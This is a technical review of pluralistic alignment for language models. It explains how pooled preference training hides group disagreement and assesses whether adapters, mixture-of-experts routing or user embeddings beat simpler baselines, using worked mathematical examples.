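# Adapters, Mixture-of-Experts and Knowledge-Enhanced Embeddings for Aligning One Model with Many Populations

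## Why one model must serve people who disagree, and which parts can differ by group

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Companies train it further to make an assistant, and much of that training uses people's judgments about which of two answers is better. People disagree about this, often for good reasons. Pluralistic alignment means training or building a model to reflect differences in human values instead of their average. Here, a population is any set of people whose judgments define success, such as a country, a demographic group, an online community, or everyone who uses a product.

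An ordinary assistant uses one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for all its users. Researchers have tried three ways to let part of the model vary. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen pretrained model, so Brazil and India, for example, could each have their own. A mixture-of-experts contains several components, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each input and how much weight each one gets. An embedding is a vector that represents a text, a person, a group or a fact inside the model. A knowledge-enhanced embedding also includes information from outside the training text, such as survey results or a user's profile. Developers can use all three to store differences between groups. It is much less clear whether these methods bring a model closer to what people prefer than a better prompt, more parameters or more data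 would.

### How preference training works

Pretraining produces a model that continues text and does little else. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a list of similar questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard remedy in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good answers. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and use the picks to train a reward model, which scores an answer by how much a person will probably like it. Last, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, using 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and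 31,000 for the final step.

The Bradley–Terry model turns picks into scores. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength $p$, and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p=e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

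Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means people pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. In practice, $r$ is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, averaged over the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the answer a person chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected.

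The last step then trains the language model, $\pi$, on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the model for moving its distribution over answers away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgements, and a language model optimised too hard against its scores will produce answers that score well but read badly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model. It replaces the score with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and fits the Bradley–Terry formula directly to the comparisons.

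Preference training is now one stage among several. Lambert places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which accounts for much of the training in mathematics and code. Questions such as how blunt a doctor should be with a dying patient have no checkable answer, so the evidence is what people prefer. The comparisons they make between responses are the main place where their disagreement can enter the model.

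### What pooling hides

The score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on the person who made the comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, identifies the underlying assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism.

Pooling comparisons without recording who made them hides whether people disagree with each other or are each close to indifferent. Suppose 60 people out of 100 always prefer answer A to answer B and the other 40 always prefer B. A wins 60% of the pooled comparisons, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=0.6$, a reward gap of about 0.41. If instead all 100 people are close to indifferent and each picks A 60% of the time, the pooled data look the same and so does the reward model.

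The reinforcement-learning step then widens the gap. In the known solution to the penalised objective above, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If people prefer A to B by 60–40, the model starts out giving both equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1, it ends up giving A about 98% of the time. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but they also push the model towards giving the majority answer almost every time.

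Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the feedback but never reaches the reward model. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little, and the students who needed the information lose a lot. (The same authors proved that pooled training ranks answers by a voting rule, the Borda count, and later proofs sharpen the point.)

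*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) recovered the individual labels that the published versions of two preference datasets had merged. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside pairs on which no annotator had a strong preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on the data scored one answer above the other by about as much on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where they agreed, even when the training data kept every label instead of the majority vote. The 60–40 arithmetic would predict a narrower gap on divided pairs. The gap probably stays wide because a reward model scores new answers by general features such as length and polish, which raise an answer's score whether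 or not annotators disagree about the pair.

In a hand-sorted sample of response pairs on which annotators disagreed, length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Disagreement over whether the model should have refused accounted for about 5% in each. A good deal of what a group-specific component could learn from ordinary preference data is therefore that some people like short answers. Learning this would improve its predictions but would have little to do with values or culture.

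People can be inconsistent with themselves as well as disagree with each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) paired prompts of similar meaning in two datasets that record who gave each score, and found that the typical annotator routinely treats such prompts inconsistently. This limits every method that models people separately. If someone's scores change between two versions of the same question, no adapter or embedding can predict them all, and a flexible one may memorise the inconsistency as if it were a real preference.

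### Three things "pluralistic" can mean

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for the field, separated three goals, and most later work uses its terms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates all three goals with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the policies a public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with this property would lay out the case for expanding the streets broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for leaving things as they are. Formally, if $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable answers to question $x$, the model's output should contain all of $W(x)$ and nothing outside it.

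Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully follows a stated perspective. If the model is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason from that priority and reach an answer consistent with it.

Distributional pluralism means matching how often each answer occurs in a population. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, then a model that answers the question many times should produce those positions in those proportions:

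$$P_M(y\mid x,g)\approx P_H(y\mid x,g)$$

where $P_M$ is the model's distribution over answers $y$, $P_H$ the human one, and $g$ the population in question.

A model can meet one of these goals and miss the others. If it always sets out all three positions on the streets, it covers the range of views but doesn't show how many residents hold each. A model that matches the 50–30–20 split exactly can still ignore an instruction to argue from the standpoint of wheelchair users.

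Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Presenting every view side by side can produce false balance. Steering towards a broadly defined group can reduce its members to a stereotype. Matching frequencies reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it requires choosing whose frequencies to match, with no obvious choice for a general assistant. The definition of "reasonable" is also unsettled. For Sorensen and colleagues, a view can qualify if large parts of the population agree with it, whereas *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, another survey (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026), defines the term by what the majority would accept. Its example is a question about cutting immigration, to which 80% of people say no and 20% say yes. Under a strict majority rule, the view held by the 20% would not count as reasonable, which seems to defeat the purpose of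 representing different views.

Most research on architecture aims at steerable or distributional pluralism. Among studies that state both a goal and a measured human population, Wu and Bodhwani counted 16 cases of work on steering, 18 on matching distributions and 4 on covering views. They also propose a test for steering that many studies skip. The test measures the distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers, first when the model has no information about the group and again after it is steered towards the group, and subtracts the second distance from the first. A positive value means that steering brought the model closer to the group's answers. Mentioning Nigeria in a prompt can easily change a model's answers, but the change is an improvement only if it moves them towards Nigerians' own answers.

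### Populations and individuals

A model can match a population's overall answers while getting every group within it wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size and a question with two options. In one group 80% of people choose A, and in the other 20% do. The model swaps these two figures, but its overall figure of 50% is still correct.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
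|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's answers that are A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The model scores 0 for the population as a whole but is badly wrong for each group separately.

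A second model that ignores groups and answers A half the time for everybody also has an overall distance of 0, but its distance from each group is 0.3. The overall score is therefore the same for a model that has learned both groups correctly, a model that has averaged them, and a model that has swapped them. On the steering test, with the model that ignores groups as the starting point, the swapped model gets $0.3-0.6=-0.3$, which means the adaptation made it fit both groups worse. Studies of group-specific parts thus need results for each group, with enough respondents in each to make the percentages reliable.

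Serving an individual is a different task again. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as related to pluralistic alignment, not as its most fine-grained level, and a calculation for Group 1 supports this distinction. Suppose a system knows only that a user belongs to this group, in which 80% choose A. To satisfy the most individuals, it should always answer A, which is right for 80% of them. To represent the group, it should answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If it does that at random, it gives an individual the answer they prefer with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Representing the group more accurately here makes the system less accurate for individuals, so a study that reports accuracy for individual users has shown little about how well a system represents populations, and a study of populations has shown little about accuracy for individuals.

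The usual demographic groups also don't capture much of how individuals differ. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, grouped raters by the values their judgments implied and found that these clusters predicted judgments far better than demographic groups of the same size. An architecture that gives each country or age band its own weights relies on the assumption that people differ along those lines, which may be a poor assumption. Dividing people into finer groups doesn't easily solve this, because each group then has fewer respondents and the estimates become noisier.

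### Where the human judgments come from

Three sources recur throughout this research. One is the World Values Survey, which has collected answers from people in many countries about religion, family, politics and work over several decades. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found two main dimensions in the answers. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The survey records people's opinions but not their reactions to chatbot responses.

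Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then held up to six conversations with language models from a pool of 21 and rated the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scores, each linked to a participant's profile. The team asked for conversations about values and controversies as well as topics of the participants' choice, so there is more to disagree about than in most preference data. All participants speak English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people.

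Community Alignment is the largest of these preference datasets, with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

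Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built it after finding a flaw in the usual way of collecting comparisons. They asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose among model-generated answers to everyday prompts, and had selected most of the answers to express contrasting values. They also put the same prompts to 21 models. People's choices spread widely over both of Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions, but the models' English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end and matched only 41% of the participants. When researchers sample four answers from a model in the normal way, the set includes a traditional answer only 15% of the time, so people who would prefer one usually can't show it. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values, which raised the figure to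 60%.

They also tested how the change affected training. With conventional candidate answers, neither prompting nor any of three kinds of fine-tuning reliably moved a model towards a chosen pole of either dimension. With the more varied candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the original in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, up from close to chance. A GPT-4o judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so these win rates measure whether a preference can be learned, not whether people were happier. The results still matter for claims about architecture, because the improvement came from changing the data, with no change to the model's structure, and a router or adapter trained on the old candidates would have had nothing to learn from.

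### Adapters, experts and embeddings

The most common adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of weight matrices that multiply the vectors passing through it. *LoRA* (2021) leaves such a matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), $r$ is 8 and the matrices have roughly 4,096 rows and columns. A $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its adapter has $8\times(4{,}096+4{,}096)=65{,}536$, or 0.39% as many. To give each group its own version, developers train a separate pair $B_g, A_g$ for each group, and all groups share the same $W$. At this size, the adapters for 256 groups would together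 have as many weights as the original matrix.

The saving comes from restricting $BAx$ to move the output along only $r$ directions, whatever the input. The method therefore suits changes that need only a few directions, and whether the difference between two cultures is such a change has to be tested. Developers normally start with $A$ random and $B$ at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes it. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that they can add $BA$ into $W$ after training and run the model with no extra computation. This is less convenient with many adapters, because a provider that merges ten national adapters must store ten full models. Keeping the adapters separate avoids this but adds a small multiplication for every input.

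A mixture-of-experts starts from a different place. In a dense model, one that uses the same weights for every input and every person, each layer contains a block known as a feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with several parallel ones. *RouterInterp* (2026) sets out the standard calculation. For each token (a word or piece of a word) with vector $x$, the router multiplies by its own small matrix to get one raw score per expert, $s=W_r x$, and converts the scores to positive weights that sum to 1:

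$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

It keeps the $k$ experts with the largest weights, a set $\mathcal{T}$, and adds up their outputs:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

With four experts and raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If $k$ is 2, the layer runs only the first two experts, which saves computation. Some designs, such as the one in *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025), rescale the selected experts' weights to sum to 1 again, here 0.73 and 0.27.

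The router chooses experts based on the token, without information about who is asking, so experts specialise in whatever divides the tokens usefully, which may be punctuation or programming languages. To make experts correspond to populations, a designer has to give the router information about the user, fix the assignment by hand, or train each expert on one group's data. Experts can be feed-forward blocks, adapters, reward models or whole language models. During training, routers tend to send most inputs to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for unequal use. But populations are rarely equal in size. If one group supplies 5% of the data and there are four experts, the penalty discourages giving that group its own expert.

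Embeddings tell the model who is asking, and the vector can enter at three points. At the input, it goes in front of the prompt as if it were a few extra words, a technique known as a soft prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did this for people who had taken part in PRISM. Each participant gets ten vectors, built from a shared bank:

$$e_i = V\cdot w_i$$

Everyone shares the $K$ components in the bank $V$, and only the $K$ numbers in $w_i$ are specific to person $i$. Learning ten separate vectors for each person in a model of width 4,096 would require 40,960 numbers per person, far too many to learn from a few dozen ratings. A second term in the training loss uses a generic embedding in place of the personal one, so the model has a sensible default for people it hasn't seen before.

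A designer can instead add the vector to a hidden state, the model's intermediate representation of the text. A matrix $U$ projects the embedding $e$ to the right width, so $h$ becomes $h+Ue$. The next matrix multiplication gives $Wh+WUe$, so a person's embedding shifts the result by a fixed amount, whatever the text says. Later layers can still mix this shift with the content, but its direct effect is to change the model's overall leaning. A LoRA adapter changes how the model responds to particular inputs, because the term it adds, $BAx$, depends on the text.

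At the router, the embedding contributes to the scores, as in $s=W_r x+W_e e$, so the same sentence typed by two people can be sent to different experts. The choice of what the embedding contains is separate from where it is used. It can start as random numbers that training adjusts to fit someone's ratings, or it can come from survey answers, a written profile or a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between named things.

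### What an architecture has to beat

Much simpler methods give the model information about its users in the prompt. The simplest adds a few lines on the person's age, country and stated values. Another looks up judgments that the same person or group made on similar questions and adds them as examples. SPICA, one such system that Shetty and colleagues discuss, selects examples based on differences between groups as well as similarity, though its tests covered only four demographic groups. Neither method changes the model's weights, so both can serve a new group the same day, but the model has to process the extra text each time.

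The third alternative is one shared model, fine-tuned on everybody's comparisons together. It is a stronger baseline than it seems, even though it looks like what pluralistic alignment is meant to replace. Kirk and colleagues point out that different people ask different questions, so a model can learn part of a group's preferences from the kinds of prompts the group tends to write, without any information about the user. If religious users ask about prayer more often, for example, a shared model can serve them by answering those questions in a way they like, with no part dedicated to them. Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X experiment is unusual in testing all these options on the same people. Two years after the original study, they invited 530 PRISM participants back for blind conversations with four models: a generic Llama model, one with the participant's profile in its prompt, one trained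 on pooled PRISM preferences, and one with the participant's own learned embedding.

Ten national adapters of rank 8 contain as many weights as one shared adapter of rank 80, so a fair test would include the shared one to control for the extra parameters. It would also include ten adapters trained on people assigned to "countries" at random. If those do as well as the real ones, the gain came from capacity rather than nationality. Separate parts also get less data, because each learns only from its own group. The median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons, while a single rank-8 adapter on one 4,096-wide matrix has 65,536 weights to train.

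## Mathematical arguments that a shared model averages its groups

A group-specific adapter or expert is justified only if a single shared model fails in a way that more data and parameters would not fix. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single reward model trained on data from several groups cannot reduce its error below a certain minimum. *CUMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with only one peak, fitted to separate clusters of values, centres on their mean. Both papers use their result to argue for a model with several components, but the proofs support only the narrower conclusion that the model needs information about whom it is serving.

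### The error of a single Bradley–Terry model

Suppose each comparison comes from one of $K$ groups, and group $k$ has its own scores $r_k$, so its members prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with the Bradley–Terry probability $p_k=\sigma(r_k(x,a)-r_k(x,b))$. Shen and colleagues assume that for every prompt, each group supplies at least a share $\rho>0$ of the comparisons. Their Theorem 3.2 then bounds the expected loss of any single score function $r$:

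$$\mathcal{L}(r)\;\ge\;2\rho K\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\bar p_1,\dots,\bar p_K\big)\Big]+H$$

The loss is the usual reward-model loss, measured in nats (natural-log units). $\bar p_k$ is group $k$'s average probability of preferring the first answer, over the pairs of answers that the language model generates for prompt $x$, and the variance counts each group equally. $H$ is the loss that would remain even if the model predicted every group's probabilities exactly, because members of a group don't always choose the same answer. The first term is the penalty for pooling. It grows as the groups differ more in their preferences and approaches zero as the size of the smallest group approaches zero.

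The proof starts from the fact that the loss equals $H$ plus the average divergence between each group's true probability and the model's prediction $q$. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least $2(p_k-q)^2$. Replacing every group's weight with $\rho$ cannot increase the sum. Finally, the average squared distance from the $p_k$ to a single number is smallest when that number is their mean, where it equals their variance. The proof holds however large or flexible $r$ is.

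As written, however, the bound is vacuous. Shen and colleagues have the language model generate the two answers independently, so either is equally likely to come first. Every group therefore prefers the first answer exactly half the time on average, whatever its preferences on particular pairs, so the variance across groups is zero. Applying the proof to each pair and then averaging fixes this, because the formula then uses the variance of $p_1,\dots,p_K$ on each pair.

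Take one pair of answers and two equal groups, which prefer A with probability 0.9 and 0.1. A model blind to the group can do no better than predict 0.5, and loses $\ln 2=0.693$ nats per comparison. A model that knows the group predicts 0.9 or 0.1 and loses $-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325$. The repaired bound gives $2\times0.5\times2\times0.16=0.32$ for the pooling penalty, a little below the true 0.368. Milder disagreement costs far less:

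| Probability of preferring A | Loss, blind to group | Loss, knowing the group | Penalty | Bound on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.320 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.180 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

An average penalty can also hide a large loss for one group. If the first group supplies 90% of the comparisons in the 0.9/0.1 case, the best blind prediction is 0.82. The majority's loss rises slightly, from 0.325 to 0.350, but the minority's rises from 0.325 to 1.563. The average penalty is only 0.146, and the bound, with $\rho=0.1$, falls to 0.064. A developer watching the overall loss could easily miss that the model is badly wrong about one person in ten.

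### Mean collapse

Sun and colleagues work with the vectors inside a language model. They describe each cultural group's values as a cloud of points with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, in a space whose dimension $m$ is the width of the model. They call two groups culturally sparse if

$$D^2\gg m,\qquad\text{where}\quad D^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top S^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)\quad\text{and}\quad S=\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}$$

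$D^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between the two means relative to the spread within the groups. A typical member lies at a squared distance of about $m$ from the centre of their own group, so the condition requires $D^2$ to be much larger than the distance from a typical member to their own centre. This is a severe requirement, because in a model of width 4,096, two groups that differed along a single direction would need means far more than 64 standard deviations apart, even though six would separate them almost completely.

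The theorem asks what happens when one bell curve has to describe both clouds. Ordinary training minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which amounts to making the data as probable as possible. For a Gaussian this means minimising the average squared distance to its mean, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu^*=\pi_1\mu_1+\pi_2\mu_2,\qquad \Sigma^*=\sum_k\pi_k\Sigma_k+\sum_k\pi_k(\mu_k-\mu^*)(\mu_k-\mu^*)^\top$$

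where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the groups' shares of the data. With two equal groups of variance 1 and centres six apart, the fitted curve sits at the midpoint, three standard deviations from either group, and its variance is $1+9=10$. The true density at that midpoint is about 2% of the density at either centre. The model's likeliest output is then a position that almost nobody holds, which Sun and colleagues call the "diluted middle".

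A Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood is centred on the mean of the data, whether or not the data are clustered, so the first half of this result doesn't depend on sparsity. Sparsity only determines whether the mean represents the data poorly. When two equally sized Gaussian groups with variance 1 have centres less than two standard deviations apart, the data are densest at the midpoint.

The Gaussian assumption matters more. Sun and colleagues use a single curve as a simplified stand-in for a dense model, but a language model assigns a probability to each possible token, and that distribution can have as many peaks as the data require. If two groups answer a ten-point survey question with 1 and 10, a model without information about group membership can put half its probability on each end and none on 5. It would match the population as a whole and be wrong about both groups, but it would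 not favor the middle answers. Reward models often don't give middling scores either, and Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges also made decisive choices on response pairs that divided annotators.

### Information or separate weights

In the 0.9/0.1 example, the penalty of 0.368 nats is the mutual information between group and choice, which measures how much knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about what they will pick. Dividing the model into parts does not tell it which group a person belongs to. If the model has one component for each group and a router whose only input is the prompt, the router cannot distinguish the groups and weights the components equally. The prediction is then $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=0.5$, and the loss is still 0.693 nats. MiCRo's first stage has a router of this kind, and only its second stage adds a description of what the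 user wants.

A single shared network can reach a loss of 0.325 if the group is one of its inputs. Suppose the groups are coded as $g=+1$ and $g=-1$, and the score gap between A and B is $wg$. Setting the one weight $w$ to $\ln 9\approx2.2$ then gives a probability of preferring A of 0.9 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. A reward model has to do this across many prompts, so the group has to interact with the content. A bonus that depends only on the group would raise both answers' scores equally and cancel in the difference. Networks with nonlinear layers can represent such interactions if they are wide enough.

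The same objection applies to mean collapse, since one network can output a different mean for each group. Sun and colleagues' theorem doesn't describe the dense models it is supposed to explain. In the proof, the dense model is a single Gaussian that ignores the user's profile, but the dense models in their experiments had the profile in the prompt, with details such as age, country and religion.

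Using several components can improve predictions slightly even without information about the group. For example, suppose three equal groups rank three answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and always choose by these rankings. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best Bradley–Terry model gives even odds on every pair, for an average log loss of 0.693 nats per comparison. A mixture of three components without group information predicts the two-to-one odds and reduces the loss to 0.637 nats, as would a dense model that takes both answers as input and predicts the winner directly. A model given the group has almost no loss.

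Finding the groups from the comparisons alone is also difficult. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 theoretical review, cites a proof that finite pairwise data cannot identify the distribution of annotator types and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

Even a recorded group label may predict a person's preferences poorly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cautions that group-specific reward functions typically rely on stable, coherent groups, and people's preferences may not form such groups. In the 0.9/0.1 example, if the label is right 80% of the time, the best prediction for someone labelled as in the first group is 0.74, and the gain over the blind model drops from 0.368 nats to 0.120. If the label is right 60% of the time, the gain is 0.013. An adapter, a router and a line in the prompt all have this limit when they depend on the same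 label.

### Gradient interference

Sun and colleagues argue for separate weights because a network that is able to represent two groups may still fail to learn them in training. Training updates each weight using the gradient, which gives the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and it updates a shared weight using the sum of all the groups' gradients. If two groups' gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel. The usual way to compare the directions is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) applies this measure to five dialects in speech models.

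Both outcomes appear in the two-group example if the score gap is $b+wg$, with $b$ and $w$ starting at zero. The model first predicts 0.5 for everyone. The gradient on $b$ is $0.5-0.9=-0.4$ for the first group and $0.5-0.1=+0.4$ for the second, so the two cancel and $b$ stays at zero. The gradient on $w$ is also multiplied by $g$, which flips the second group's sign, so both gradients are −0.4 and the groups reinforce each other. Conflict on one weight therefore does no harm if another weight can use the group label. In a large network, training is not guaranteed to find such a weight quickly.

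Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, prove that a single shared network can fail to learn what its groups have in common. Their data come in clusters, and every input contains a faint marker of its cluster. The correct output is the sum of a pattern specific to the cluster and a pattern common to all of them. The common pattern's sign and size vary between clusters so that its effects add up to zero. An ordinary two-layer network never learns the common pattern. In $d$ dimensions, its neurons' alignment with that pattern stays at around $1/\sqrt d$, roughly what a random direction would have. The cancellation makes the common pattern take about $\sqrt d$ times as long to learn, and by then the neurons have settled on the cluster-specific patterns.

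A mixture-of-experts learns the whole function. Its experts begin with small random differences, and each starts to learn one cluster's pattern. The router uses those differences to learn the markers and sort the inputs. Each expert then trains on a single cluster, where the common pattern no longer cancels out.

This is the best theoretical case for separate components, because the shared network can't use the group information even though the input contains it. But the setting it assumes is very different from a language model. The network has two layers and starts from random weights, the marker is tiny compared with the noise, and the experts and the router are trained in separate phases. A pretrained language model has dozens of layers and can process a plain-text label such as "Country: Thailand".

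No one appears to have published a measurement of conflicting gradients between groups of people who hold different values. Sun and colleagues provide only indirect evidence. Accuracy on survey questions fell by 2.56 percentage points when all the experts contributed to every answer instead of the top two. The closest measurements concern other kinds of difference. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared gradients from the same texts in standard American English and African American Vernacular English, and found them less alike than gradients from unrelated texts in standard English. This suggests that wording strongly affects gradients, but it is weak evidence about values, and gradients can be dissimilar without pointing in opposite directions.

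*HY-WU (Part I)* (2026) trained one shared LoRA adapter on several kinds of image editing. Gradients from the same task agreed, but those from different tasks were often nearly unrelated or pointed in opposite directions. Fine-tuning with far more trainable weights gave similar overall performance, which suggests that capacity alone did not resolve the conflict.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, used a proxy that is easier to compute, which is how often two goals favour different answers. In data with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on 2.7% of pairs, and a single model improved on both at every weighting tested. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77%, and no weighting improved both. The proxy failed on data rated by GPT-4, where length and repetition distorted the scores. Tsoi and Dönmez attribute such trade-offs to conflicting gradients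 but did not measure the gradients, and they studied qualities of an answer rather than groups of people.

Separate clusters would not by themselves prove interference either, because two cultures could lie far apart inside a model and still need compatible changes to its weights. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of texts and found that the similarity of their embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of the LoRA gradients they produced in Llama 2 7B.

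### How far apart real groups are

Sun and colleagues do not test the sparsity condition on data, and survey research gives reason to doubt that it holds for countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which country of origin explained on average only 2–12% of the differences between individuals' values. *Burnout among psychotherapists*, a survey in 12 European countries, found a similar pattern and cites a 67-country study by Fischer and Schwartz in which differences between countries were negligible.

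If country accounts for a share $s$ of the variance in a value, the squared gap between two randomly chosen countries averages $2s/(1-s)$, in units of the variance within a country. The shares of 2% and 12% therefore give average squared gaps of 0.04 and 0.27, or gaps of roughly 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. With gaps this small, the midpoint between two countries is an ordinary opinion in both. For a single value, the sparsity condition requires a squared gap far above 1.

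This doesn't rule out sparse groups. The formal condition concerns a model's internal vectors, which nobody seems to have checked. A profile that combines religion, age and country could also separate people better than country does. Concrete questions may also divide countries more than abstract values do. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans but endorsed gender equality less strongly. A chatbot is more likely to be asked about gender equality than about equality in the abstract.

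### What separation costs

Small gaps make separate parts harder to justify, because each part learns from less data. Suppose two groups' true averages on a question differ by $\delta$, $n$ people in each group answer it, and individual answers vary around their group's average with standard deviation $\sigma$. Estimating each group separately gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. Pooling doubles the data but places both estimates at the midpoint, $\delta/2$ from the truth, so its error is $\sigma^2/2n+\delta^2/4$. Separate estimates are better when

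$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}<\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}+\frac{\delta^2}{4}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n>\frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.2$, the threshold is 50 answers per group. For the typical gap between countries, the threshold is $(1-s)/s$, where $s$ is the share of variance that country explains. This gives 49 answers if country explains 2% of the variance and about 7 if it explains 12%.

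The two can also be blended, by starting from the pooled average and moving part of the way towards the group's own. The best fraction is $n\delta^2/(n\delta^2+2\sigma^2)$, though in practice a developer has to estimate $\delta$ and $\sigma$ first. For $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=0.2$, the expected squared errors are:

| Answers per group | Separate | Pooled | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
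| 50 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.0045 |

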